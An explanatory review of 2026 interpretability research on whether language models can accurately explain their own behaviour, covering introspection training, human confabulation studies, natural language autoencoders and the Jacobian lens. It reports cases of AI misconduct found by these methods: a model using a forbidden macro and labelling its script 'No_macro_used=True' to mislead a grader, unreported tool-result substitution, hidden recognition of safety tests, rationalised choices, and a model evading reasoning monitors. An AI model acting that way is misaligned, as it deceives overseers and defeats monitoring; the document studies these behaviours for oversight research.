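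The researchers used standard interpretability methods to find the correct answers. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could handle new cases. The researchers also trained other models to answer the same questions about the original model. If a model has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that outsiders lack, it should explain itself better than the other models do.

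The table gives results for the first kind of question, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model being explained. The first score measures how closely the descriptions of new features matched reference descriptions. The second score, from a harder test on the model's full activity at a token, measures how well the descriptions predicted where similar activity would occur. The maximum for both scores is 100.

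| Source of the description | New features | Full activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access, since Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than a much larger model did. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same family, explained Llama 3.1 8B just as well. The advantage may come from representing information in a similar way, which a closely related model also does. Li and colleagues found that a model explained another better the more similar the two were. On the full activity, training improved on the untrained model by only about six points.

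This task is still quite different from asking a model why it said something. The researchers gave the explaining model the exact vector to describe, so it didn't have to find the relevant part of its own activity. They also trained only the copy that does the explaining, so strictly speaking it describes an earlier version of itself.

The question about removing words comes closer, because it asks what made a difference to the answer. Li and colleagues found signs of privileged access there too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found none. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how they would behave if the prompt were different. Both improved substantially, including on a kind of prompt they hadn't trained on. But when each model was trained on the same data about the other, it predicted the other's behaviour just as well as the other model did.

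This kind of training may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a hint changed an answer, since an accurate prediction is useful whatever its source. But the result is not evidence that the models used introspection. They may have learned about their own behaviour from examples, as an outsider would.

Some evidence for self-knowledge comes from models without such training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict the first model's later behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations by a different model that had given the same answer. This held in every model family tested, including Gemma 3, which doesn't write long reasoning before it answers.

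A model could have this advantage without any record of how it reached the answer. If it tends to give price a lot of weight, it will choose by price and will probably also give price as the reason when asked. The explanation would then be informative because the same tendency produced both it and the choice.

In an experiment Lindsey describes, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for the attributes of the options, so the models could not have relied on common knowledge to explain their choices. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved their reports. This is good evidence that models can know what generally drives their decisions, but it doesn't show that they can tell what drove a particular one.

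Not every negative result counts against privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than they predict other models'. Sampling temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. The software applies it after the model has produced its probabilities, so the model's activity contains no direct record of it. Even a model with perfect access to its own activity would have to infer the temperature from the text.

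### Stockings and jam

People also give wrong reasons for what they do. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their best-known study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings without knowing that all four were identical. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, according to *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the shoppers gave reasons such as the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

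Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani's *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* provides some independent support for the right-hand preference, which they found when people took chopsticks in a cafeteria and identical products in supermarkets.

Haiku's account of its sum is much like the shoppers' explanations. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions from general ideas about what would plausibly cause the response. Quality is the usual reason for preferring one pair of stockings, and carrying the 1 is the usual way to add 36 and 59. An onlooker who knew nothing about what happened inside the shopper or the model could have given the same explanation.

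*Magic at the marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) describes a closer parallel to the planted word. Supermarket shoppers tasted two jams and smelled two teas, and chose their favourite from each pair. The researchers secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches.

Claude models did better with planted words, but a random word is much easier to disown than a jam the taster ranked second a minute earlier. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison, using choices such as indie or blockbuster games. The researchers inserted text into the model's turn that favoured the option it consistently rejected. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the text as foreign in 9 to 35% of cases, depending on how it was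 inserted, and never disowned its own text. Recognition depended mainly on whether the style matched the model's own, so the model may have noticed unfamiliar wording without consulting any earlier preference.

The comparison with people is also limited because Haiku learned to explain sums from human writing. It would describe carrying the 1 even if it had nothing in common with human psychology. Its resemblance to the shoppers comes partly from copying people, so it isn't independent evidence that Haiku and people work alike.

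A shopper also has to rely on memory, because the state her brain was in when she chose has passed. A model's earlier activity is still available when someone asks about it, because the software has stored it or can recompute it from the same text. So the evidence needed for a true explanation often exists, even if the model has never learned to use it. The gains from training on injected concepts suggest that models can learn to use some of it.

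Researchers can also establish the cause of a model's answer more easily than the cause of a person's choice. Nisbett and Wilson could show only that position influenced the shoppers as a group. Some shoppers who picked the right-hand pair would have picked it anywhere on the table, so they were right to deny that position had mattered. With a model, a researcher can suppress the suspected cause in a single conversation, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes.

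## What do readings of internal activity show that the text leaves out?

Researchers can only suppress a cause they already suspect. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that turn a model's internal activity directly into words, which makes it easier to look for influences the model never mentions.

### Putting an activation into words

The first method is the *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the *verbaliser*, receives the residual stream vector h from one token and one layer, in a place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only that description and tries to rebuild the vector.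 If its attempt is ĥ, training reduces the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser by giving higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a closer match. The researchers score the match from 0 (no better than always guessing the average vector) to 1 (perfect), and their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the match improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where a text stops. Training on these summaries alone brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. So the descriptions begin as one model's guesses about another, and later training favours whatever improves the match.

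In one example of an answer settled early, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that answer instead of using the tool's. An attribution graph supported this interpretation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

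### Recognising a test without saying so

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so testers check whether its text mentions being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked the internal activity of Opus 4.6, on seven tests of alignment and nine of ability. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, used the NLA to describe the activity at each, and had a language model judge whether each description referred to a test. They counted a response as showing recognition of a test if at least one description did.

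By this measure, the model recognised that it was being tested in more than 5% of responses on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, it never said so in its text. It said so in more than 5% of responses only on a blackmail test, in which the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In one response, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and did not mention a test, but the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations.

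The measure uses a broad definition of recognition. On GPQA's science questions, it counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as recognition, but a model can notice that a question resembles a benchmark without believing that anyone is testing it.

The measure can also miss a model's recognition that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, it found less recognition than the text contained. The fifty randomly sampled tokens seldom include the short passage where the model mentions a test, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't show that recognition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures only to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

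Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect that belief. Adding a vector for being tested raised the NLA's measure of the belief on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. This is weaker support than it seems because they added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA's description could have changed even if the model's belief had not.

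They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise. Rewriting the prompts changed the wording as well as the presumed belief, so the NLA may partly have been detecting the wording, as a probe can.

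### Is the description invented?

Some of the claims in an NLA's descriptions of internal activity are certainly false. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check such claims against the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were true more often than claims that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from a description made the vector harder to rebuild than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying single claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the rebuilt vectors came to match the originals more closely.

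These checks cover only the NLA's statements about the text. Its statements about what the model believes or intends might be more reliable or less reliable, and they can't be checked against the text.

The two copies might also communicate through a hidden code. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French, the reconstructor did almost as well as before, which is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording.

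Still, a description can help identify or reconstruct an activation without being a good account of it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier system of this kind by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than that system did. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a case in which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

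The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might guess at the text and write what usually goes with such a text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with three versions of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three read the same text, but the verbaliser gave a different answer for each. At least part of the description must therefore come from the model's activity.

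A model's internal activity may contain more information than its answers reveal. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B was asked to name attributes such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activity than when given the text. But the verbaliser, which writes these descriptions, may have learned in training to draw inferences that the original model never makes.

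The most convincing check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on the couplet about the carrot. They took the NLA's description of the line break, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to Opus 4.6's activity, at the line break only. The new rhyme appeared in roughly half the attempts, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so adding the difference may simply have made that word more likely.

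Their second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of a single token in the system prompt and used the resulting vector to steer the model at that token. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit replaced only the word for the consequence, so the description had apparently captured something the model used to choose its number. The steering ended before the answer began, so it couldn't have acted directly on the answer token. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

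### What a model is in a position to report

The second method is the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses to separate content that a model could put into words from the rest of its activity. It works like the logit lens but first multiplies the vector by a matrix J_ℓ:

JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = W_U Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

J_ℓ describes how a small change at layer ℓ alters the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. Averaging removes directions that lead to a word only in one unusual context. J_ℓ gives one direction for each word, such as the directions for "spider" and "ant" used in the swap. A representation along one of these directions is *available for report*, even if the model never mentions it. The *J-space* is everything that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can express together.

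In the simplest test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport and then named it. Swapping the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" changed its answer to "Rugby". The swap was almost certain to work, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words.

The researchers therefore also made concept vectors without the lens, the same way Lindsey's vector for "bread" was made. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, yet swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five words in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers held the relevant J-space directions at their original values. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore seems to have little influence on whether the model can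 name that concept.

The test is still slightly circular, because the part inside the J-space is by construction the part that most resembles the directions for words. But the J-space affects more than naming. After "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". This is a single example, but it shows, in a newer model, the same kind of backward planning as the "rabbit" couplet.

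A training experiment supports the link between what a model could say and what it does. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write honest reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it without interruptions on reports about software bugs fabricated earlier in the conversation, and its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-space directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, while the untrained model's score stayed at 0.25.

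### Content that affects the output without being reportable

The same swap can change one use of a piece of information without affecting another. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
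| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence added switches language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the first two kinds of answer changed on essentially every trial, and the other two hardly changed. The model must represent the language somehow to continue in Spanish, but it evidently doesn't rely on the representation it uses to name the language. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so finding a word there, as with a probe, doesn't show that the model is using it.

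In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It started new lines at about the right place, although the line width was missing from the J-space. No numbers appeared in the lens as it wrote, and changing numbers there did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65".

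Whether a model can report something depends partly on what it is doing at the time. The line length affected the output before the model could report it, and the question made reporting it possible. If someone asks such a model why it started a new line, it may give the correct length even though the representation behind its answer played no part in the line break.

A model seems to depend less on the J-space when it writes out its steps. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, across a range of layers, accuracy on school maths problems fell much less with written steps than with direct answers. They think the text holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

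These results mean that an unremarkable reading is only weak evidence that a model is behaving well. *Verbalizable Representations* warns that training might make a harmful behaviour so automatic that it bypasses the J-space, as the line breaks do. The lens also covers only concepts whose names fit in one token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a similar concern about NLAs, since a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to put the trigger into words.

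### A faithful account and a useful one

*Monitorability* is whether someone reading the written reasoning could detect misconduct, which is different from faithfulness. Reasoning that omits a hint is unfaithful in one respect, but it may still contain everything a reader needs to notice a problem.

A blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5 shows how an incomplete account can be useful. In 71% of runs, the model said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that removing the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from the model's activity cut that figure to 3% and raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 of 180. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the good behaviour, but not the only one, because the altered model still refused on ethical grounds in most runs. If the model explained a refusal only by saying that this is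 "clearly a test of my ethics", it would leave out those other grounds, but the tester would still learn that it might behave worse when it thinks the situation is real.

Convincing text can also hide a problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task in which Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are small stored programs. It used one anyway and put "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. In the NLA's descriptions, this line was meant to mislead whoever graded the task, a purpose the model's text never mentioned. A careful reader could have found the macro from the script alone. The evidence for the motive is weaker because the NLA's descriptions can be partly invented.

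Models can also argue well for a choice they didn't make. In *Verbalizable Representations*, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 questions without an accepted answer and started its reply with the option it had consistently rejected. In 88% of cases, it went on to argue for that option. Just after the planted choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, far more than when the planted choice was the one it preferred. The researchers interpret this as an objection that the model doesn't voice. On that reading, the argument is a rationalisation, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the model had preferred the other option.

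Written reasoning may also become less revealing as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. These findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and OpenAI found no evidence of secret messages in ordinary-looking text.

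OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. That comparison is harder to interpret if the flags depend on what the reasoning reveals, because a model whose reasoning reveals less would receive fewer flags for the same behaviour.

OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. Tomek Korbak, a member of its technical staff, wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that monitoring the reasoning "has no good substitute now". One obstacle for NLAs is the amount of computation they need, since they write about 500 tokens for every activation they describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run them on every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. The Jacobian lens needs much less computation,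 only one matrix multiplication per layer.

Findings from these methods can also look worse than they are. In one audit, Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one without saying so. The Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything, when the model had nothing to hide yet. *Verbalizable Representations* traces the word to the system prompt, which had described the tool calls as private.
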